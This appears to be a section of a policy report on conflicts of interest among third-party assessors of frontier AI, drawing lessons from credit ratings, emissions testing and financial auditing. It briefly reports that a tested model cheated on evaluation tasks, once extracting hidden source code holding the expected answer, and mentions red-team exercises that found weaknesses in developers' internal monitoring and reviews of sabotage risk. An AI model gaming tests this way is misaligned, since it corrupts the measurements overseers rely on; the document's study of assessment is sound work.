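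Their ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fitch's share, about 14 percentage points, was associated with a rise in ratings equivalent to one in five companies moving up a notch. After controlling for each company's finances and fixed characteristics, the estimate fell to one in nine, with weaker statistical support. The estimate for individual bonds was about one in 17.

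The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe investments. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These figures come from one version of the analysis. Accounting ratios predicted defaults just as well in both kinds of industry, so the decline wasn't simply due to defaults becoming harder to predict.

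Opinion shopping is also an unlikely explanation, because both older agencies rated nearly all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which corresponds to a fall in L in the strictness condition.

But Fitch didn't enter industries at random. Some unmeasured trait of an industry could have both attracted Fitch and pushed up ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) reexamined the result with this problem in mind and found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

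Other studies of competition among raters also have mixed results, which suggest that a new competitor can loosen standards but doesn't always. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Doherty and colleagues, who found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began competing with the only existing agency. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and S&P's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business.

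### Emissions tests at private garages

Car emissions tests are a simpler case because the car either meets the limits or doesn't. In New York State, licensed private garages run the tests at a price that the state sets, so they can't win customers by charging less, but they can by passing their cars. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the following year, and the garage may also lose repair work worth far more than the test.

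*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional nearby station reduced failures by a little more than 1%.

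Several comparisons suggest that competition raised pass rates by encouraging cheating. Some stations test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, so they have no customers to lose. Having more stations nearby didn't raise their pass rates. One way to cheat is to erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, which the test rules made easier for cars from 2000 or earlier. Competition raised pass rates for those older cars but had almost no effect on newer ones. It also had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

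The effect of competition is small next to the total amount of cheating. Bennett and his coauthors cite studies from New York, California and Mexico which estimate that inspectors fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. Reducing the number of competitors would therefore leave most of the problem in place. The threat of revocation hadn't solved the problem either. In 2010, New York audited stations nearly 7,000 times and revoked 66 licenses, well under 1% of the stations.

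### Who finds violations in factories

Clothing and electronics brands often want evidence that their suppliers don't use child labor, lock fire exits or underpay workers. Private auditors inspect the factories, and either the brand or the factory pays them. Short, Toffel and Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the brand did.

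Audit teams also reported more violations when their members had more training and experience and when at least one member was a woman. They reported fewer when an auditor had visited the same factory before. Payment is therefore only one influence on how strict an audit is, and a brand that pays for its own audits could still get a weak audit if the team is inexperienced or has visited the factory before.

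These results are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many violations the factories really had. A returning auditor might report fewer problems because the factory had fixed them after the first visit. A factory that volunteers to pay for an audit might be better run than one whose customer insists on it. The link with training is harder to attribute to differences between factories, unless auditing firms send their better-trained auditors to the factories with more violations.

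### When auditors resist their clients

The main evidence against a general tendency toward leniency comes from financial auditing. When a company is in financial trouble, its auditor must decide whether to issue a going-concern opinion, which warns that the company may not survive the next year. The warning can frighten lenders and customers, so the client has a strong incentive to press the auditor to leave it out.

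In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied when auditors warned that financially distressed US companies might not stay in business. Auditors who earned more from a client, whether for the audit or for other services, were no less likely to issue the warning. The researchers concluded that the risks of a lawsuit and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

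Reynolds and Francis had reported a stronger result in *Does Size Matter?* (2000). They measured each client's size relative to the local office that audited it, since that office would suffer most from losing the client. The offices of the largest audit firms were, if anything, stricter with their bigger clients, which makes sense if a large client's collapse brings bigger lawsuits and worse publicity. Both studies used data from before Arthur Andersen's collapse, so the auditors weren't reacting to that.

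*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) accounted for company performance differently and concluded that the evidence didn't support the 2002 paper's claim.

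Auditors may well be strict about going-concern warnings and more flexible about smaller matters. If a company goes bankrupt a few months after a clean report, everyone can see the mistake and someone will probably sue, but a slightly generous estimate of next year's bad debts may never be discovered. The experiment that found a modest bias toward the client among Big Four auditors used ambiguous cases like the bad-debt estimate.

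### Why selection makes the results hard to read

Companies choose their assessors in most of these markets, and assessors can turn companies down. This selection can hide leniency as well as exaggerate it. Suppose auditors should warn about 50% of their high-fee clients and 40% of their low-fee ones, because a company in deeper trouble needs more audit work and pays more for it. If the auditors withhold one in five of the warnings they should give about high-fee clients, they will warn about 40% of each group. A researcher who can't see how much trouble each company is in will wrongly conclude that fees have no effect.

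If companies shop for assessors who are sincerely more optimistic, paying clients will get better verdicts than other companies even if no assessor gives in to pressure. A difference in verdicts is therefore not enough to show that pressure caused it.

Studies that compare assessments of the same company are less vulnerable to this. Jiang and his coauthors compared two ratings of the same bond, and Baghai and Becker compared ratings of the same issuer in the same year. The emissions study has a similar advantage because it includes garages that test their own fleets. But none of these researchers decided who would pay or which assessor would get which client. An experiment in Gujarat, India, assigned auditors to factories at random, which makes its results easier to interpret.

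### How far the evidence carries over to AI

As the strictness condition implies, AI auditors are more likely to become lenient over time because they have few clients. But having many clients isn't enough to keep assessors strict. Garages cheat even though no single driver is worth much to them, and they have very little chance of losing their license.

Client size probably has the same effect, at least for specialist assessors. A nonprofit or startup that evaluates frontier models could depend on one developer as heavily as any rating agency depended on a large bank, and Efing and Hau's results suggest it might then favor that developer. Losing an AI developer would hurt a large accounting firm less, though it may still matter a lot to the partner in charge of the account. Auditors' strictness toward large clients is somewhat reassuring, but it seems to come from fear of lawsuits and scandal.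 We could expect similar strictness from AI assessors only if they faced a similar risk.

AI assessors will probably get repeat business more often than assessors in the older markets. A driver returns once a year, while a frontier developer may release several models in that time, each of which needs an assessment. Assessors who work inside a company for months will also get to know its staff well, and the factory audits suggest that familiarity goes with fewer reported problems. But a long relationship also gives the assessor access to information, which is the best explanation so far for why issuer-paid ratings might have become more accurate. AI assessors need that access more than rating agencies do, because so much of the evidence is inside the company. Overall, long relationships could make AI assessments either more or less reliable.

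How quickly a mistake comes to light depends on what the assessor approved. If an assessor says that a released model will refuse to help with cyberattacks, outside researchers can test the claim within days and embarrass the assessor if it is wrong. This should make assessors less likely to drift toward leniency than raters of corporate bonds, whose issuers may not default for ten or twenty years. But outsiders can't check whether a developer's internal monitoring works, or test models the developer uses only internally. Assessors have the most freedom to be lenient about catastrophic risks, because a wrong verdict may never be discovered.

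Finally, drift is more likely in AI because there is no agreed pass mark. In Efing and Hau's data, big clients gained the most on complicated deals, where leniency is easier to hide. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine existing audit regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) and found that governments tend to do more of the auditing themselves when risks are uncertain and claims are costly to verify. The study describes these regimes but doesn't measure how well they work. For AI, it recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests.

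A numerical pass mark would help less than one might hope. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars that should have been newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The rating agencies also had numerical standards. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) found that the AAA share of 916 CDOs was on average 12 percentage points higher than the agency's own model allowed. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, the limit was 43% of the deal, but the agency rated 69% AAA.

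A pass mark does provide evidence of cheating. Griffin and Tang could measure how generous the agency was only because its model had produced a number to compare with the final rating. An AI developer that commits in advance to a test and a threshold gives an inspector a similar basis for comparison, even if the assessor later finds a reason to excuse a failure.

AI auditing currently has one advantage over bond rating, because a pass is worth less to the company being assessed. Bond issuers needed good ratings to reach many buyers, while the accord attaches no legal benefit to a good report. Safe harbors would add such a benefit.

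Drift would also be much harder to detect in AI. Bennett and his coauthors needed millions of tests to find an effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point, and even the large effect in structured products took more than a thousand ratings to establish. Six developers with a few assessments a year won't produce nearly that much data. Anyone supervising AI assessors will have to read their working files and repeat some of their tests, because supervisors will learn very little from pass rates alone.

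## How AI assessors depend on the developers they assess

Unlike bond raters and private garages, several of the best-known assessors of frontier AI take no fees from the developers they assess. But they still need access to the model, computing power to test it, internal documents and, often, permission to publish the results, and the developer controls most of these.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most assessors had the same access as ordinary users. A few had earlier or greater access, usually under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Participation was voluntary, and assessors relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other AI assessors. They know these arrangements first-hand, but some of their employers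 would gain from the wider auditing that the paper recommends.

### Who pays the assessors

Most of METR's income comes from donors, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text that developers use to measure and charge for use of their models). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so refusing AI companies' money has not kept it small.

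METR has also tightened its rules on donors. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company.

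The ban, as METR words it, covers employees but not investors. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it, and that fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An assessor funded by donations can still be funded by people with a stake in the companies. A donor at that distance has no obvious way to influence a report, though, and Tallinn has spent years funding work on AI risk.

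Apollo Research specializes in testing whether models scheme against their developers or users. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally charges clients a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an industry like other established ones. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company does not take part in that company's evaluation. These rules remove the most obvious incentive to favor a developer, but Apollo, like any firm paid a flat fee, still has an interest in being hired again.

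An assessor that accepts free tokens from a developer may be no more independent than one that charges it a fee. A contract sets the fee, while the developer can stop supplying free tokens whenever it likes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) classifies resources by whether the provider can withdraw them at will. Under this scheme, an assessor with a philanthropic grant controls its own resources for as long as the grant lasts, but an assessor that relies on a provider's credits has only partial control.

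Schellman, the cybersecurity assessment firm, has an ordinary commercial relationship with its clients, who choose and pay it. By contrast, taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, and no developer can put it out of business. But the Institute has no legal power to make developers provide their models, so it too depends on their cooperation.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Schellman | UK AI Security Institute |
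|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Donations, plus a small EU contract | Market-rate fees for its evaluations | Client fees | UK taxpayers |
| Payment or credits from developers | No payment, but free access and tokens | Payment, never tied to the result | Payment | No fees, but voluntary access to models |
| Freedom to publish | Developers have held approval rights over reports that use their confidential information | Its published norms include no right to publish without a client's approval | The client normally decides who sees the report | Developers and the institute keep most terms confidential |
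| Disclosure of ties | Names its donors, publishes its conflict policy and promises to disclose unresolved conflicts in its reports | Publishes part of its conflict policy | Follows its profession's rules, but doesn't normally publish what each client pays | Staff declare their interests within government |

Some nonprofits disclose more about their funding than METR does. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR lists its funders without amounts, which readers need to judge whether an assessor could withstand losing a funder it offended.

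### Why a nonprofit that refuses fees can still be dependent

The earlier strictness condition compares V, the value of the business an assessor risks by being strict, with the value of the license it risks by being lenient. A nonprofit that charges nothing has no fees to lose, but V also includes the other benefits of working with the developer. Donors support METR partly because it can see things that outsiders can't. Suppose a hypothetical nonprofit receives $30 million a year in donations and would lose a fifth of them if a major developer shut it out. Access to that developer is then worth $6 million a year to it, about as much as a large audit contract.

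The other side of the condition is weaker too, because no government licenses these assessors. They have no accreditation to lose, so L is zero. Conscience and reputation keep them strict instead. Reputation may matter more to a nonprofit than to a commercial firm, because the nonprofit's donors are paying for independence and would presumably leave if it seemed too close to a developer.

The evaluations listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* suggest how much assessors depend on developers' cooperation. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR published between March 2023 and September 2026, it labels 12 "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three all covered models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR also tests some closed models after release without their developers' help, but every listed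 formal report on a closed model was a partnership.

Developers can offer many levels of access. At the lowest level, the assessor sends prompts to the finished model and reads the replies. Most assessors get only this, according to Brundage and colleagues. Better access might include a version without the usual safeguards, the model's private reasoning, or internal documents. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version of the model without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. A developer that wanted to punish a critic could withhold the raw reasoning next time without ending the relationship.

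METR needed that cooperation to reach its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It had planned to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it excluded those attempts.

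METR's three estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, and it called none of them robust. It based its judgment that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose those scores selectively. But when an independent measurement fails, the assessor may have to rely on the developer's own, and such a wide range leaves a lot of room for judgment. METR handled this well by publishing all three estimates.

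Developers also decide how long before release an assessor gets the model. In an exercise that METR described in March 2026, one of its employees had three weeks to look for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In another, which METR described that October, one of its employees and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research had three weeks to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. Three weeks was enough to find new vulnerabilities in both exercises, but the results can't show how many remained.

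Waiting until after a model's release can make an assessment stronger. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its users or developers in a catastrophic way was very low, but they would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An assessor who must finish before release doesn't have that evidence. But most assessments examine a system at only one point in time, and developers often update systems after release without giving assessors a chance to look again.

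Some independent researchers have no contract with the developers they study. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend the accounts of researchers who report flaws. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* argues that the risk of suspension alone may deter people who need the same accounts for their other research.

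Adan and her coauthors have tried to study the effects of this kind of dependence, using 12 African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by national AI safety institutes. They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, models and funding it needs. Projects that had authority over the design but not over these resources never achieved more than partial independence. In the joint exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models, while Kenya's institute built tasks and translated data, but there is no record of it running a model.

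The finding follows partly from the definitions, since the researchers count an assessor as independent only if it can keep working without risking its access. Most of these projects were also struggling with scarce resources rather than with a frontier developer that disliked their conclusions. Still, the distinction applies to frontier AI, where an assessor may be completely free to design its tests but unable to run them without the developer.

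Staff also move between assessors and developers. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and so did Jade Leung before she became chief technology officer of the UK institute. Few people outside the companies understand frontier models well, so an assessor that refused to hire the companies' former employees would be less competent. Barnes described the pay that AI companies offer as "skyrocketing", which makes it harder for METR to recruit and gives an assessor's employees a reason to stay on good terms with a possible future employer. Nobody seems to publish systematic figures on these moves, and the assessors' rules on financial interests don't settle how to handle an employee who hopes for a job offer.

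### Who approves the report

METR has been open about how little formal independence it had in its early work. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* describes its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, and adds that nobody should consider METR to have audited either model.

By the summer of 2026 METR could see much more, but OpenAI could still stop it from publishing. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

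METR had put nearly the same warning on its November 2025 report about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The review of its earlier report on GPT-5 led to three redactions. METR's Sato later listed these as details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and said none of them affected METR's conclusions. As far as the published notes show, OpenAI's right of approval changed little in those months.

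Anthropic's terms have also included a veto. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact sensitive passages or veto the whole review. METR could tell readers if anything had been redacted. METR began the review on March 6, shared a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and published on May 8. Anthropic neither redacted nor vetoed anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

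A veto that nobody uses can still make the published record less informative. Readers see only the reviews the developer didn't block, and the assessor writes knowing that the developer could block the draft. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR announce from the start that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if no review had appeared. Epoch AI had no such term with OpenAI, which funded its FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. Epoch didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on FrontierMath. Epoch later explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier.

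The March review of Opus 4.6 went further in letting an outsider judge what the developer kept secret. METR read the complete report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It agreed that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little about the risk, although it thought some information in one passage could have been published with little downside. It also objected that Anthropic had attributed one redaction to "public safety reasons" when operational security was also a reason. Readers who can't see the removed passages can therefore learn whether someone with less at stake thinks the secrecy is fair. However, METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have published the other material it sent privately.

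That private correspondence is harder to interpret. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR withdrew or softened some of its criticisms as a result. For example, METR was concerned that Anthropic's training environments might reward a model for seeking power. After Anthropic sent results from further automated scans and explained that people had checked the 4% of environments where the scan had failed, METR reduced the problem from "significant" to "minor". METR may have learned that it was wrong, which is what a review of drafts is for, or it may have heard only the facts that helped Anthropic.

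METR marked these changes, and some of the private information weakened Anthropic's case. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to its predecessor that the older model's good behavior was reassuring. After learning more about how the training had changed, METR thought the models might be too different for that argument to hold.

Confidentiality also limits discussion inside the assessor. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved can see information about unreleased models, which they refer to by codename. This is a sensible protection against leaks, but it leaves fewer colleagues who could tell the team that a draft is too lenient.

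### The developers' case for choosing assessors and limiting access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues for most of these limits in a report on third-party assessment. It says developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It also says assessors should receive only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it.

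The security argument for limiting assessors' access is strong. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are among the most valuable things a developer owns, and a version without safeguards could help someone plan an attack. Each assessor with access to the weights is another place they could be stolen from. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models, and later someone systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes that no sensitive information was accessed, but an assessor holding deeper secrets would be a more attractive target.

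Assessments can also expose trade secrets. A full record of how a developer tested a model can reveal how it trained the model, and an assessor may work for several competitors at once. METR itself thinks it is reasonable for developers to check drafts for accidental disclosures.

The third argument is that good assessors are scarce. Few people know both AI evaluation and a field such as biological weapons, and outside assessors' methods vary in quality. The Forum concludes that assessors need careful selection. A bad assessment could waste a developer's time or reassure the public about a model that needs more scrutiny. Developers can also direct limited expertise to the models closest to dangerous thresholds, whereas requiring the deepest assessment of every release would leave less of it for those models.

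These are good reasons for someone to screen assessors and control what they see, but weaker reasons for the developer to do it. An outside body could check an assessor's security and competence, and the Forum itself lists accreditation and sustainable funding among the things the field still needs. Security also can't justify much influence over the assessor's conclusions, because a reviewer can remove secrets from a report without controlling its findings.

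The Forum's preference for the minimum necessary information is also a problem because assessors often can't know what they need until they have seen it. For example, Anthropic's February risk report relied on a survey of the company's employees, and METR learned only from private correspondence with Anthropic that one employee had never directly answered the key question. A developer that decides in advance what is necessary may, in good faith, leave out a document that would have changed the result.

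### What is known about leniency in AI assessment

No published study has measured whether AI assessors go easier on the developers they depend on. The restrictions developers place on assessors are well documented. Developers have held vetoes, chosen when and how deeply to involve assessors, and suspended researchers' accounts. This is evidence that developers can pressure assessors, but not that any assessor has softened a verdict.

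The best-documented disagreements show assessors criticizing developers they depend on. In a review that Anthropic could have vetoed, METR (2026) found that the company hadn't adequately supported its claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements, and the most skeptical answer available was "less than 50%." Even if all 16 had chosen that answer, the survey couldn't have distinguished a 1% chance from a 49% chance.

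Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic privately told METR that one of the five had never directly answered, so Anthropic's report had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR rated this a significant issue and disclosed it publicly.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported such automation after months of public use. It had also agreed with the main conclusion of the sabotage report in March. The risk may have been very low both times. But an assessor that wanted to keep its access could criticize a company's methods quite freely and still accept its conclusions, since a complaint about survey design does a developer little harm, while a verdict of unacceptable risk might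 delay a product. There is no evidence that METR did this, but its published reviews would look much the same if it had, which is another form of the selection problem in the older industries.

METR also dominates the evidence because it discloses so much. Some developers' system cards, the documents they publish about new models, mention outside assessors without naming them, and Brundage and colleagues found that the cards often omit the assessment methods too. An unnamed assessor has little public reputation to protect, so it would risk less by being lenient, and researchers have none of its work to study. METR's publications are therefore a poor guide to how the rest of the field behaves.

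Comparing METR's partnership reports with its independent ones wouldn't settle the question either, because the three independent reports all cover Chinese open models, which differ from the closed ones in ability as well as in METR's relationship with their makers. A better test would give several assessors equal access to the same model, with only some of them dependent on its developer. Nobody has run such a test, and a developer would have to agree to it.

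Drafts may be a more practical source of evidence. METR published two versions of its May review. The first assessed Anthropic's report as it stood, and the second allowed for the corrections Anthropic was expected to make. The second version drops one significant issue and one minor one, and METR explains why in an appendix. If every assessor kept its first draft and a record of the developer's comments, an inspector could see how often assessors removed criticism after the developer read it, and whether new evidence justified the change.

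## Conflict-of-interest rules for AI assessors

Conflict-of-interest rules limit what an assessor can gain by pleasing a developer. Most of them reduce V, the term in the strictness condition for the value of the business an assessor risks by being strict. Financial auditing has the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules, and most proposals for AI assessors borrow from them.

### Bans on ownership

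An assessor who holds shares in a developer loses money if a harsh report lowers the share price. A developer that owns part of an assessor can influence it by voting on its directors or refusing it more capital. US securities rules bar an audit firm, the people who work on the audit and their immediate families from any direct investment in the client, however small. They may hold an indirect investment, such as a mutual fund that owns some of the client's shares, as long as it isn't material.

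An inspector can check for direct holdings by comparing the assessor's staff list with the developer's register of shareholders. This is more reliable than trusting staff declarations, but someone determined to keep a stake could still hold it through a friend or a trust.

In AI, the ban would affect many of the people best able to audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier AI experts own equity in the developers, and that former employees of private companies may struggle to sell it at short notice. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose it.

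AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard for outside evaluations, is stricter. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the standard calls for the recusal of anyone who holds direct equity in the evaluated company or has an immediate family member who does.

### Bans on consulting for audit clients

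In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Side business like this makes the client more valuable, and it can leave auditors checking their own firm's work. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore banned audit firms from selling the following services to the public companies they audit:

- bookkeeping and other work on the client's accounting records or financial statements
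- design and installation of financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations, fairness opinions and contribution-in-kind reports
- actuarial services
- outsourced internal audit work
- management functions and human resources
- services as a broker, dealer, investment adviser or investment banker
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit
- any other service that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board bans by regulation

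An audit firm can still sell its client tax advice and other services that aren't banned if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. It can also sell the banned services to companies it doesn't audit.

An AI version of the list would presumably cover writing a developer's safety framework, building its monitoring tools, supplying its training data and recruiting its safety staff. Kalkar and colleagues propose that IVOs not sell advice or remediation to the companies they evaluate.

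The line is harder to draw for remediation than for the other services, because a good assessor explains what needs fixing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an IVO to recommend corrective actions in its report and later give an opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate. The IVO would judge a plan it had partly shaped, which is a mild version of checking its own work. If the IVO also sold the developer the repair, the conflict would be much worse, because it would profit from finding problems and then from declaring them solved.

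Supervisors can use invoices to check compliance, and US-listed companies must also publish what they pay their auditor for audits, tax advice and other services. The easiest way around the ban is to do the consulting before or after the audit. A firm can design a developer's controls this year, end the consulting contract and bid for the audit next year. It can also comply with the ban during an audit while hoping to win consulting work from the developer once the audit contract ends. A ban needs to cover a few years before and after the audit to prevent this.

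### Limits on income from one client

A fee limit stops an assessor from depending too heavily on one client for income. The international ethics code for accountants sets the threshold at 15% of the firm's total fees for clients of wide public interest, such as listed companies and banks. If one of these clients accounts for more than 15% two years in a row, an accountant from outside the firm must review the second year's audit before the firm issues its opinion. If this continues for five years, the firm must resign after the fifth opinion, unless a regulator agrees that the public interest requires it to stay. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five years in a row, and exceeding it leads only to a review.

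An assessor that specializes in frontier AI could hardly meet the 15% limit. Even if it served all six of the accord's signatories and earned the same from each, every client would provide about 17% of its fees, and it would need a seventh equal client to get below the limit. An assessor that earned $10 million from one developer would need about $57 million from other sources. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit for this reason, and note that assessors could stay under a limit more easily if they also worked for companies outside frontier AI.

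A large accounting firm could easily meet the limit even if the partner in charge depended on one client, so the limit should apply to the partner or local office as well as the firm. Inspectors would also need to count discounts, free computing power and work for the developer's affiliates, or developers could pay in forms the limit doesn't cover.

### Fees that do not depend on results

Almost every proposal bans fees that depend on the findings. The ban removes the most direct reward for leniency, and an inspector can check compliance by reading the contract. It also excludes no experts, since anyone can agree to a flat fee.

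But a flat fee can still depend on results in practice. A developer might pay in stages and cancel the contract after an unwelcome interim finding, or might informally promise to hire the assessor again. A supervisor could require the developer to pay the full fee even if it cancels, but informal promises are hard to prevent as long as developers choose their assessors.

### Cooling-off periods

Auditors who hope to work for a client may avoid upsetting it, and those who have just left a client may be reviewing their own decisions. To address the first problem, Sarbanes-Oxley bars a firm from auditing a client whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accountant worked on the client's audit at that firm within the past year. This gives audit firms a reason to discourage such moves. To address the second, US securities rules keep a client's former employees off any audit that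 covers a period when they worked there.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions for AI. These could also help developers protect trade secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests contractual cooling-off periods for assessors who work inside a company, since an assessor who moved straight to a rival could take those secrets along.

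Employment records make it easy to detect an assessor who openly joins an assessed company during the cooling-off period. It is nearly impossible to detect an informal offer of a job that starts after the period ends, or an assessor's private hope of getting one. Companies can also choose a job title that the rule doesn't cover. A rule for AI would need to cover senior researchers as well as executives, because a technical assessor is more likely to want a research job.

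### Rotation of partners and firms

Rotation replaces assessors before they grow too close to the client or too invested in their earlier judgments. Section 203 of Sarbanes-Oxley limits the lead audit partner and the partner who reviews the audit to five consecutive years each with the same company. Securities and Exchange Commission rules then bar them from that company's audit for five years. The US doesn't require companies to change audit firms, but the European Union generally does after ten years, with some extensions.

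The evidence for rotating partners is mixed. Carey and Simnett's 2006 study of Australian audits found that partners who had served a client for a long time were less likely to warn that a distressed company might fail. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used unusually direct data from China on the corrections auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Auditors made more corrections in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the new partner's first year. The rise in the last year suggests that partners become more careful when they know someone else will soon read their files.

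In a large American study using confidential inspection data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) found no evidence that audit quality fell as a partner's tenure grew, and little sign that new partners caught more problems. American audit firms plan carefully for changes of partner, which may explain why these changes made so little difference, good or bad.

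Changing the whole firm carries a bigger risk because the new auditor knows less about the company. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) studied US companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors had more often failed to warn of trouble when they were in their early years with the company. In Italy, where companies had to change audit firms after nine years, Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later.

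The loss of knowledge from rotation would probably be worse in AI. Charnock and colleagues report that METR said some of the weaknesses it found in Anthropic's monitoring would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. They recommend continuous assessments by people embedded in the company, which would build that knowledge but also the familiarity that rotation is supposed to prevent.

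A five-year limit for lead assessors is too long for AI. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to report at least every six months, so one lead assessor could sign ten reports before reaching the limit. In the "moral seduction" example from the accounting literature, auditor and client were covering up violations together by the fourth year. A better rule might be to replace the lead assessor every two years while keeping some of the technical team. This would retain most of the knowledge and ensure that a newcomer regularly reads the old files.

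### Public registers and the trouble with disclosure

A public register of interests lets readers see assessors' ties but doesn't remove them. Disclosure is politically easy because it costs little and excludes nobody from the work. It can also backfire, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed experimentally in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

Participants guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received advice from another participant who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. The researchers told some guessers about this conflict but not others.

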